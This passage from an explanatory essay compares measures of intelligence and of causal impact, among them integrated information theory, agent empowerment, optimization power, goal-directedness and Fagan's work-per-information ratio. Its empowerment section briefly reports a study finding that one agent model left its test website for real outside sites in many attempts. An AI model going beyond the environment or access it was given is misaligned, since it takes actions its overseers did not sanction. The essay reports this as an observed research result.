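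By contrast, a chess program that searches until its time runs out will examine more positions before each move on the faster processor, and will usually choose better moves. Because it now responds differently to some of the same positions, it has a new and more successful policy in Legg and Hutter's terms. Its capability at chess has risen, and so has its universal intelligence, though only slightly, since chess contributes a tiny amount to the total. Its intelligence on Chollet's measure has not risen, because that measure is based on the information a system needs for learning, not the time, and this program learns nothing from its games. Faster processing therefore increases intelligence only under some definitions, and only when the program can use the extra time to find better answers.

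The third upgrade in the original argument was a larger neural network. Larger networks are often better at their tasks, so this is probably the upgrade that most deserves to be called "smarter". But successful networks also tend to gain users, which is a separate change. We can isolate the effect of adding users by keeping the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, the same while the number of users rises from one to a million. If the network saves each user ten minutes a day, the total time saved each day rises from ten minutes to about 19 years. Empowerment, measured in bits, also becomes a million times larger if the conversations are independent and each allows the same range of replies.

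Only the network's reach has changed. It would still answer any given question in the same way, so it is no more intelligent under any definition based on what it would do. A million copies might be more intelligent as a group if they shared their discoveries, but copies with fixed weights in separate conversations do not share them.

The 19 years also depend on the baseline, which here is having no such network. If the users would otherwise have used a rival network that saved them nine minutes a day, the difference would fall to about 1.9 years, even with both networks unchanged.

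### Effects inside a system

The camera also appears in *integrated information theory* (IIT), which measures how much a system affects itself. The neuroscientist Tononi introduced IIT in 2004 as a theory of consciousness, meaning subjective experience, not intelligence. But because IIT uses the terms cause, effect and information, its central quantity is easy to mistake for the one the original argument needs.

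Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start by listing properties that they think every conceivable experience must have, such as being a single whole. They then translate these into physical terms using *cause–effect power*, the ability to "take and make a difference", which means that other things can affect it and it can affect them. They hold that to exist physically is to have this power, so even a rock has it. A conscious system must also take and make a difference within itself, and it must do so as a whole, so that dividing it into independent parts would destroy some of its cause–effect power. They call the total *Φ* (phi) and equate it with the quantity of consciousness.

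The camera fails the second requirement because no photodiode on its chip affects any other. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008) notes that cutting the chip into a million separate photodiodes would not change the camera's performance. Each photodiode has only two states, and the chip's 2^1,000,000 states exist only for an outside observer who looks at the whole chip.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, explains how to calculate an early version of Φ. You divide the system into two parts, A and B, set A at random while holding B fixed, and measure how many bits of variation appear in B's next state. You then do the same in the other direction and add the two numbers. Φ is the sum for the division across which the least information flows, with an adjustment so that very lopsided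 divisions aren't chosen automatically. Two photodiodes that don't affect each other have a Φ of 0. Two lamps that each copy the other's previous state score 1 bit in each direction, for a total of 2.

By this standard, a very small device can rank above the camera chip. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a "minimally conscious" photodiode with only two parts, a detector and a predictor. Bright light turns on the detector, which turns on the predictor, and the predictor makes the detector more sensitive to light at the next step. Because each part affects the other, the pair is conscious to a very slight degree under IIT.

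Aaronson objected that systems that do almost nothing can have an enormous Φ. His first example multiplies a long list of numbers by a fixed table. He chose the table so that every large part of the result depends on every large part of the input. CD and DVD players use a closely related calculation to correct errors. He calculated that with a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain.

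Aaronson reports in a second post, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, that Tononi sent him a 14-page reply agreeing that an even simpler system, a flat square grid of XOR gates, would be conscious. An XOR gate is an electronic component that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Aaronson estimates that Φ for such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would have a Φ of about a thousand and a trillion gates about a million. A single line of gates would have a tiny Φ however long it was. A big enough grid could have a higher Φ than any brain while "doing nothing at all that we'd want to call intelligent".

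The two disagree about what this means for the theory. Tononi argues that science often overturns common sense, and that IIT should be tested against evidence about the brain. For example, the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, but removing it hardly affects consciousness, which IIT can explain by the cerebellum's lack of internal connections. Aaronson compares a theory that makes the grid conscious to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. He adds that Tononi relies on the ordinary judgment that the cerebellum isn't conscious, but rejects the same kind of judgment about the grid. This is a serious objection to IIT as a theory of consciousness. But Tononi's defense doesn't require the grid to be good at anything, so whoever is right, the grid has a great deal of causal effect on itself and no apparent ability to solve problems.

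IIT also allows the opposite combination. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, concluded that digital computers would experience "next to nothing" even if they behaved just as people do. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared pairs of systems built from simple on/off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer running a stored program that perfectly simulated the other. The two did the same things, but under IIT they did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system was doing. Findlay and colleagues use a computer's internal workings to judge only whether it is conscious, whereas Block used the internal workings of his lookup table to judge it unintelligent. On their view, the computer could still be as intelligent as its behavior suggests.

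No one can settle these comparisons by measuring Φ in an actual camera or computer. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. They also argue that a high Φ does not simply mean "more consciousness", because states of consciousness may differ along several dimensions.

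Researchers have measured rough stand-ins instead. In one series of experiments, they sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and scored how varied and widespread the electrical response was. Scores were reliably lower in deep sleep and under anesthesia than during wakeful rest. IIT predicts this, though Barrett and colleagues note that other theories of consciousness may explain it equally well. A chess master's score would presumably also fall under anesthesia, but nobody would conclude that the anesthetic had made them less intelligent, in the sense of what they could do once awake.

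### Do more capable agents have more empowerment?

Unlike Φ, which concerns effects within a system, empowerment concerns a system's effects on its surroundings. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimated it for language models that act by clicking, typing and using software tools. People usually have to write many tasks to test such agents. Song and colleagues proposed that empowerment could serve as a proxy for general capability, because an evaluator can estimate it without knowing the agent's goal.

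Their revised definition, *effective empowerment*, measures the information that an agent's actions carry when it behaves as it normally does, instead of the maximum over every possible way of acting. This allows skill to affect the score. If the codebreaker uses all eight keys equally often and the toddler only ever presses one, the codebreaker's effective empowerment is 3 bits and the toddler's is 0.

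To estimate it, they trained one model to score how well a later observation, such as a web page, fits with the current one. A second model did the same but was also given the agent's latest action. The estimate is the average improvement from including the action. In simple games where they could calculate the true value, the rank correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put everything in the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

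The results from the games gave some support to the proposal. When Song and colleagues stopped asking agents to reason in writing before they acted, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a game of moving around a grid, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. Performance also fell. Letting agents remember more of their previous steps raised both empowerment and performance.

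A later test used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on sites that imitate real ones. It compared four models from 2024 and 2025, all far weaker than today's best. On three of the four types of site, the rank correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

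The reward in these comparisons also favors speed, since an agent earns less for a success that takes more steps. This makes a considerable difference to the results for the Reddit-like forum:

| Model | Effective empowerment | Tasks completed | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 bits | 14% | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 bits | 5% | 21.2 |
| o3 | 0.39 bits | 17% | 19.7 |

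OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest effective empowerment of the three models. It had about the same influence per action as GPT-4o mini but succeeded more than three times as often. Effective empowerment may therefore be a better measure of how quickly agents reach a goal than of whether they reach it.

A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly on the forum tasks but had a fairly high score. In 40 percent of its attempts, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Its actions determined which of a wide variety of pages it reached, but this didn't help with the tasks.

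Song and colleagues found something similar when they compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On airline tasks, the larger models had both more effective empowerment and higher rewards. On retail tasks, where the models completed only 3 to 7 percent, the order was reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands, each of which returned a different error message, and the estimate counted these messages as influence.

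Despite these failures, effective empowerment did better than simpler measures. The variety of states an agent visited had a correlation with reward of 0.16 in WebArena and −0.71 in τ-bench, while effective empowerment had correlations of 0.39 and 0.71. The τ-bench figures are weak evidence because they come from only six combinations of model and task type. The study suggests that more capable agents tend to have more control over where they end up, with exceptions in both directions.

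There is also a theoretical reason to expect this tendency. Under certain assumptions, an agent's effective empowerment guarantees it a minimum average reward. The key assumption is that rewards are spread evenly over everything that could happen, so an agent with more control has more chances to reach something valuable. Rewards in real tasks are rarely spread this way. For example, an agent that must find the price of one printer gets no reward for being able to reach a thousand other pages.

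Another experiment by Song and colleagues shows an agent's influence rising while the agent stays the same. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and about −0.09 bits for invalid attempts (the estimate can be negative, although true mutual information cannot). Finding the password took some intelligence. But logging in let the agent do far more without changing its weights, and it would have gained the same access if someone had given it the password.

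### Influence that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that an agent can have a great deal of influence and still be unable to get anything it wants. They considered a person whose AI assistant controls which of the person's actions work, and they were concerned that assistants built to maximize people's empowerment might leave those people worse off.

In their example, the person has four possible goals, seven on/off toggles and three steps to act. One assistant makes the toggles work but blocks every action that leads to a goal. At each step the person can flip one toggle or leave them all alone, which makes eight options per step and 8³ = 512 possible histories. The person therefore has log₂ 512 = 9 bits of empowerment but can't reach any of the four goals.

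The other assistant freezes the toggles and makes the goal actions work. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or never reach any, so there are only 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. The person is certain to reach whichever goal they choose. An assistant that maximized empowerment would pick the useless toggles, and adding more toggles would widen the gap without limit.

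Ruiz-Serra and colleagues place a third quantity, *goal revelation*, between influence and success. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. It can be high even when the person always fails. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee, and trying for either one works 90 percent of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal on average. If the controls are swapped, so that trying for tea brings coffee and trying for coffee brings tea, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets the right drink.

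These examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each. In 57.8 percent of the environments, the situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. Across situations, empowerment, revelation and a measure based on the ability to reach goals had average rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.75. The simulation favored empowerment because every possible outcome was somebody's goal and no controls were swapped. Adding useless toggles would lower the agreement.

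Their proof does establish a link in the other direction. An agent that can reliably reach any one of N mutually exclusive goals must have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. An agent therefore can't be good at achieving varied goals in its actual surroundings unless it can have some effect on those surroundings. But the minimum depends on the number of goals, not on how much the world changes when the agent reaches one. For four goals, it is 2 bits, whether the goals are settings on a thermostat or futures for a city.

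## Can intelligence be measured by the results a system brings about?

Most definitions of intelligence concern what a system would do, so a system could score highly without affecting anything. Two proposals are based on actual results instead. Yudkowsky's *optimization power* measures how unlikely an outcome as good as the actual one would be by chance. Fagan's theory measures how much physical work a system sets off for each unit of information it processes. If either is a good account of intelligence, then intelligence is much more closely linked to impact than it is under the other definitions.

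### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky assumes that a system has preferences that rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. He takes the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and converts it into bits:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

Suppose a teacher has ten desks, each of which can face forward or backward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, so the best one scores 10 bits and the second best scores 9. A random arrangement scores about 1.4 bits on average, because random choices are sometimes good. Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes an example in which a one-in-a-million solution scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling letters at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match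 a Shakespeare play, which puts the play far above 40 bits.

Suppose a city planner has to zone each of ten districts for either housing or industry. There are again 1,024 plans, and the best one again scores 10 bits, although the result affects far more people. Yudkowsky describes a more extreme case, a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, setting it to "saved" scores 1 bit, a tenth as much as arranging the desks perfectly.

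Optimization power therefore can't measure impact. Like empowerment, it ignores how much is at stake. But empowerment counts the outcomes a system could choose, whatever it wants, while optimization power depends on how well the actual outcome fits the system's preferences, so it measures only directed effects. When the friend drives a visitor to the airport, it counts the visitor's arrival but not the cyclist getting wet.

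An observer who doesn't know a system's preferences has to infer them, and careless inference can make anything look like an optimizer. After 30 coin flips, someone could suggest that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, and the score would be 30 bits. *Defining optimization* points out that anything a system does can be scored this way. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences only when doing so shortens our total description of what we see and expect to see. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it "wants" to land heads adds nothing useful to the description. Attributing a destination to a friend who is driving is useful because it predicts where the car will stop.

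Yudkowsky also argues that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that some optimizer produced it. One reader pointed out an exception, which arises when we know that any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do this well only once in 1,024 tries. A good result is evidence of intelligence only if an intelligent system was more likely than chance to produce it.

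### From results to intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is relying on the engineers who designed it. That may explain where the bits came from, but it doesn't make the buyer any smarter. Yudkowsky agreed that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires the system to use few resources and succeed at many kinds of problem.

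The definition requires efficiency partly because of evolution. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, which chance alone would almost never do, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of trials. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have produced far better designs. The definition also requires breadth, which rules out specialists such as chess computers. He adds that a good definition should respect creative shortcuts, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand when the rules of chess don't apply.

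Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, both get 40 bits per trillion. But the second may be much better designed, because an 80-bit solution is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one. Hanson thought this simple division made little sense and recommended the economist's *production function*, which describes how output on a task depends on each input. Yudkowsky replied that economists compare different inputs by their market prices, which depend on how intelligent the buyers and sellers are. He conceded that his own division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking.

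A further difficulty is that some unlikely results are easy to achieve. A reader compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, the bits must alternate between 0 and 1. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be an audio file of a pleasant song. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores lower, but the task takes real skill, while a few lines of code can do the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. It would be the harder task for someone who could only try sequences at random and learn whether each one passed. The reader replied that if the feedback showed how close each attempt came, the alternating sequence would still be much easier.

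I think the reader's example shows that bits measure how rare a success is, whereas intelligence has more to do with how hard that success is to find.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but pressing the first scores far more bits of optimisation.

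Repetition raises the score too. Arranging the desks perfectly in a thousand classrooms scores 10,000 bits, even if one short program does it every time. Yudkowsky acknowledges a related ambiguity about Deep Blue. Its programmers solved the problem of chess once, by writing the program, but the program has to find good moves again in every game.

### Compared with what?

The number of bits also depends on how someone lists the outcomes. If the teacher's desks can face left and right as well, there are 4¹⁰ arrangements, and the same perfect classroom scores 20 bits instead of 10. Another commenter pointed out that if the list includes countless ways for the laws of physics to break, a system that prefers that they don't will score extremely well just because those laws keep holding.

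*Towards Measures of Optimisation* avoids this by replacing the count with a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the various outcomes if the system does not act:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

Outcomes that break the laws of physics have almost no probability by default, so adding them to the list changes almost nothing. In an example from the discussion, the owner of a tidying robot thinks the room would have a one in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. If the owner had thought the chance was one in 1,048,576, it would have scored 20 bits for the same job.

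A critic objected that this makes optimization power partly a fact about the owner's beliefs. In reply, someone suggested a controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room with and without the robot. The baseline would then come from observation instead of someone's beliefs, but the experiment wouldn't always give a usable number. If the room never became tidy in the trials without the robot, the estimated probability of a tidy room would be zero and the score infinite.

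It isn't always clear what "without the system" means, either. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) raises three possibilities: the matter that makes up the system is gone, is present but inactive, or was never there. These may give similar answers for a robot but may not for evolution, since it is hard to say what living things would be like if evolution were present but inactive.

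The choice of baseline matters most when a system has few ways to act. Suppose a paralyzed person works out the best arrangement of the desks but cannot move or speak. The desks end up where they would have been anyway, so the person's score is no better than chance. If someone provides an eye tracker and follows the person's instructions, the score rises to 10 bits, although the person is no more intelligent than before. Yudkowsky seems to recognize the problem when he writes that an intelligent entity should be able to build a wagon if it wanted to "and had hands", but a formula based on the actual outcome does not account for whether a system has the physical means to act.

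A reader of the 2012 post proposed replacing the signals that leave a person's brain with random ones, and using the results as the baseline. This would compare what people do only with what they could have done. Another reader suggested a correction, which makes the score the value of the actual choice minus the average value of all available choices, divided by the standard deviation of those values (how widely they spread). Suppose one person can choose among all 1,024 arrangements and another among only four, with values evenly spaced in each case. If both choose the best available, their optimization power is 10 bits and 2 bits, but their corrected scores are 1.73 and 1.34.

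This only partly closes the gap. If someone cannot act, every choice has the same result, so the difference and the standard deviation are both zero and the score is undefined. The baseline would also differ between a person paralyzed by brain damage and one paralyzed by nerve or muscle damage, even if both reasoned equally well. Nor are random signals a neutral baseline. A car whose controls receive random signals will probably crash, while an empty car stays parked, so a bad driver will look skilled compared with the first and harmful compared with the second.

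### How much better?

Since optimization power uses only the ranking of outcomes, it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A natural remedy is to use *utilities*, numbers that represent how strongly a system prefers one outcome to another. But utilities have no fixed zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility or multiplying every utility by 5 leaves the preferences unchanged, so neither should affect the score.

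*Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews two attempts. One measures every utility from the worst possible outcome, and calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Changing the zero or unit of utility doesn't affect this score, but adding an imaginary, worse outcome that has no chance of happening does. The other attempt draws on work by John Wentworth, who showed how to translate utilities into probabilities so that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to reducing the number of bits needed to describe outcomes. In this version an extra bit is an extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in score between two actions.

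The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), proves that no measure can have all the desired properties. It also presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up one of them. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would make the average result at least as good as the system's. This change is measured by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The robot that always tidies the room still scores 11 bits, and one that succeeds half the time scores about 4.5.

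This proposal separates optimization from impact especially clearly. Suppose the robot also digs up the garden, which its owner doesn't care about. The digging greatly disturbs the default, but the robot gets no credit for it because a much smaller disturbance would have produced an equally good result. *Optimisation Measures* calls this extra disturbance "wasted motion".

### Recovering from disturbance

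A bottle cap is a standard problem case for definitions of optimization. If an open bottle in a backpack would stay full only one time in a thousand, and we rank outcomes by how much water stays in, a cap that keeps all of it in scores about 10 bits, the same as the teacher with the desks. Yudkowsky could reply that "the cap seals the bottle" is a simpler description than "the cap wants the water to stay in" and lets us predict just as much. That reply would exclude the cap based on how we describe it rather than on what it does.

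*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something pushes it off course on the way. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it will not put spilled water back. A house with a thermostat does, because it returns to about the same temperature after someone opens a window. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A flood that scatters furniture across a town changes far more than a thermostat does, but it does not bring the furniture toward any particular arrangement.

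A marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge. Flint accepts that his optimizing systems are systems with *attractors*, the mathematical term for states toward which a system naturally moves. *Defining optimization* calls simple cases of this "boring", because people are usually interested in surprising or impressive optimization. Recovery from disturbance may be a useful sign that an effect has a direction, but a system can recover without being intelligent.

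The test also applies to the whole system, so it doesn't separate the thermostat's contribution from those of the heater and the walls. Someone could estimate the thermostat's contribution by removing it and checking whether the house still returned to the same temperature. To learn about intelligence, they would also need to know how many targets the same component could reach and in how many environments, and a thermostat would do badly on both.

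### Predicting behavior from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, look at a system's decisions instead of how rare its results are. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behavior. For a single decision among n options, a simplified version is

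$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(D) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

D is the option the system takes. π is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to that option, and β sets the goal-seeker's assumed competence, from always right through random to always wrong. At each level of competence, the model is the most random one that achieves that level. The score is the improvement in prediction over random guessing, using the best-fitting β.

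In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal probability and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. A model that assumes the mouse wants the cheese and goes toward it 80 percent of the time predicts its moves better than random guessing does, which gives the mouse a score of 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Scores are in *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats equals 1 bit.

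MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying all the utilities by a constant leaves the MEG score unchanged. A mouse is no more goal-directed if it cares a million times more about the cheese, or if its choice also determines what happens to a city. They also proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. A positive MEG score therefore requires some causal influence but does not depend on how large the effects are.

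The difficulty of the goal does affect the score. In a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and tested the best policy for each size. Scores fell as the goal got easier, because more policies would have succeeded, which made success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. In another test, making the policy more random lowered scores toward zero.

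Goal-directedness is not the same as intelligence. A perfect mouse that faces a hundred separate choices between left and right can score a hundred times as much as one that faces a single choice, but it is no cleverer. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full score of 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could fix this. The score also depends on which possible goals are considered. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way is as goal-directed as possible toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be informative.

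### Work per unit of information

Optimization power and MEG both leave out the stakes. Fagan's measure of intelligence, χ, includes them. Its numerator, *causal work*, is the energy that becomes irreversibly spent outside the agent's boundary, in everything the agent could affect within a given time, minus what would be spent there under his passive baseline:

$$W_{\text{causal}} = W_{\text{actual}} - W_{\text{passive}}$$

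This includes energy that an action merely releases, because Fagan wants to capture cases in which flipping a single bit sets off a large automated response. The denominator is the amount of information processed irreversibly, measured here in nats. Overwriting an old sensor reading counts, because nobody can recover the reading. By *Landauer's principle*, which Fagan generalizes, erasing information always requires a minimum physical change, usually the release of heat.

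Suppose two identical controllers run the same program, receive the same readings and send the same command to open a gate. Each irreversibly processes 1,000 nats. One controls a toy gate that lets a kilogram of water fall ten centimeters, releasing about 1 joule. The other controls a dam gate that lets a million kilograms fall 50 meters, releasing about 490 million joules. The first has a χ of about 0.001 joules per nat and the second about 490,000, so by Fagan's formula the second is about 490 million times as intelligent as the first.

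Fagan could reply that the boundaries are wrong. He treats the choice of boundary as part of the problem, and identifies the agent with the smallest boundary that maximizes his measures of efficiency. If each agent includes its gate as well as its controller, the two agents are no longer identical. But an engineer could swap the controllers, and each would then get the other's score without any change to its program or memory. The score is therefore a property of the whole installation, and most of it comes from the height and weight of the water.

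The theory is also inconsistent about which effects count. Its introduction describes intelligence as "goal-directed work" per nat, but the main formula counts all causal work, whether or not it serves a goal. Fagan offers a second measure for cases where the goal matters:

$$\chi_{\text{goal}} = \frac{W_{\text{goal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

Here W is only the part of the causal work that serves a goal someone has specified. If the dam controller opens the gate by mistake and floods a village, χ includes all 490 million joules, while the goal-directed version includes none. This is an improvement, but if both controllers do exactly what their owners want, all of the work serves a goal in both cases, and the dam controller's score is still 490 million times the other's.

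Other cases suggest that energy is the wrong unit for most goals. If the village is already at risk and the best decision is to keep the gate closed, a controller that does this does almost no causal work. If it closes a gate that would otherwise have leaked, less energy is spent than under the passive baseline, so its causal work is negative. The goal-directed version could fix this only by counting prevented damage as positive work.

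Another problem with dividing by information is that a system gets a higher χ if it skips checks that turn out not to change the result. A simple switch that processes 1 nat and opens the dam at the same moment as the controller has a χ a thousand times higher, even though the controller may have used its other 999 nats to check that the valley was empty. Fagan's ratio is still useful as a measure of efficiency, since it is higher for a system that gets the same results with less processing.

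### Two controllers, one gate

The two identical controllers are also a useful test of the other measures, because any measure of their intelligence should give them equal scores.

| Measure | What it adds to the size of an effect | Scores for the toy and dam controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | Preferences and a default distribution | Equal if equally good results are equally unlikely by default |
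| Flint's test | Recovery from disturbance | Both pass if each returns the water to a target level |
| MEG | Predictability from a goal | Equal if they face the same choices |
| Fagan's χ | A passive baseline and the cost of information | Dam about 490 million times higher |
| Fagan's goal-directed χ | The same, plus a specified goal | Same gap if both do their jobs |

The measures that pass do so because they leave out the amount of water. They need additions to measure intelligence, since a marble can pass Flint's test and a mouse can get the maximum score on MEG. The most important additions are probably Yudkowsky's two requirements, efficiency and breadth. Fagan's measure already includes efficiency, but it needs breadth and some way to separate a controller's contribution from that of the energy stored behind the gate.

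One way to measure intelligence by results is to connect two controllers in turn to the same floodgate, with the same sensors, computing power and instructions. If one repeatedly gets better results, the water cannot explain the difference. Repeating the comparison with a greenhouse, a railway and a warehouse would show whether the advantage was general. This is close to Yudkowsky's partial ordering, and it makes results a reasonable measure of intelligence. But the more intelligent controller doesn't necessarily have larger effects. In a wet spring, the worse controller might open the gate and flood the valley, while the better one would keep it shut and leave the valley as it was.

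## What has large effects without being intelligent?

Outside controlled tests like the one at the floodgate, people often see only an effect and have to infer its cause. Many things with no intelligence have large effects, and a single case is enough to refute the evidence reading, the claim that a larger effect always shows greater intelligence. These effects arise in several different ways, so revising the claim to exclude one kind may not exclude the others.

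### Force and accumulation

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck what is now Chicxulub, Mexico. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), the impact and the environmental catastrophe that followed wiped out about 76 percent of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds.

The asteroid's energy depended only on its mass and speed, so it could have a large effect without information, options or goals. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A rock ten kilometers wide arriving at 20 kilometers per second carries about 3 × 10²³ joules, roughly 600 trillion times as much as the falling water at the dam gate described earlier.

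Cyanobacteria changed the planet much more slowly. These single-celled organisms use sunlight to split water, and release oxygen as waste. Each cell releases a negligible amount, but oxygen built up in the air once the cells together produced it faster than rocks and other gases could absorb it. Klotz, who puts the age of cyanobacteria at 2.7 to 3.5 billion years, credits them with making all later oxygen-breathing life possible. Crows are surely more intelligent than cyanobacteria, but they have had little effect on the air. Doubling the number of cyanobacteria would double the oxygen they release without making any cell more intelligent.

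### Triggers and amplifiers

An asteroid brings its own energy, whereas a trigger releases energy stored elsewhere. In a relay, a small current through a coil closes a contact, which lets a much larger current flow through a second circuit. A detonator is a small, sensitive charge whose shock sets off a larger, more stable one. If someone does one joule of work pressing a button that detonates a ton of TNT, the explosion releases about four billion joules. It would be the same size if a falling book had hit the button.

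In the LessWrong post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) notes that anyone with a bank password, the combination to a safe or the US nuclear codes can have effects far out of proportion to that small piece of knowledge, because the world is already set up to respond to it.

John Wentworth asked how much control over an outcome a single bit of observation can unlock, and the post answers that there is no limit. In a simple version of its example, an agent writes a row of bits, and a lock compares the first one with a secret bit. The lock copies the rest of the row to a target only if the two match. An agent that can see the secret bit always gets the target it wants, whether the target holds ten bits or ten billion, while an agent that has to guess fails half the time.

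The post then shows what else has to be in place by describing a lock built from reversible operations, since the laws of physics do not seem to destroy information at the microscopic level. Even a minimal lock, which swaps two bits if two others match, uses up two "fuel" bits, one set to 0 in advance and the other to 1. The person with the key supplies the match, but need not have supplied the lock or the fuel.

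### The butterfly

A detonator works in almost any conditions as long as its parts are intact, but other small causes have large effects only because everything else happens to be arranged in a particular way. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reran a weather simulation after rounding one number from 0.506127 to 0.506, and he got a dramatically different forecast (Campbell, 2025, *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*). Eleven years later, he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas (Lorenz, 1972, *Predictability*).

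Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, so Lorenz relied on pairs of simulations that began almost identically. The differences between them grew, and he considered the evidence overwhelming that the real atmosphere behaves the same way. But he left open whether a butterfly could set off a tornado. A butterfly disturbs only a small volume of air, and its influence might not spread through calm air or cross the equator. Scientists still disagree. Campbell quotes the atmospheric scientist Roger Pielke Sr., who says that a flap cannot cause a tornado "under any circumstances", and the mathematician Bo-Wen Shen, who calls the idea a metaphor that nobody has proved or disproved.

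Lorenz pointed out that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, so can every other butterfly flap, and so can the movements of larger animals, including people. A flap could also just as easily prevent a tornado. He therefore proposed that tiny disturbances may change the order of weather events but not how often they happen.

The size of a butterfly flap's effect depends on how we measure it. If we compare actual history with history without the flap, the difference might be a whole tornado. The average effect of intervening to make butterflies flap more would be about zero, because more flapping doesn't make tornadoes more common.

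### Who will be born?

Some philosophers think that ordinary human actions are like the flap of a butterfly's wings. *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (Shiller, 2020) quotes a story that James Lenman used to argue for this in 2000. In about 100 BC, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so if Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed.

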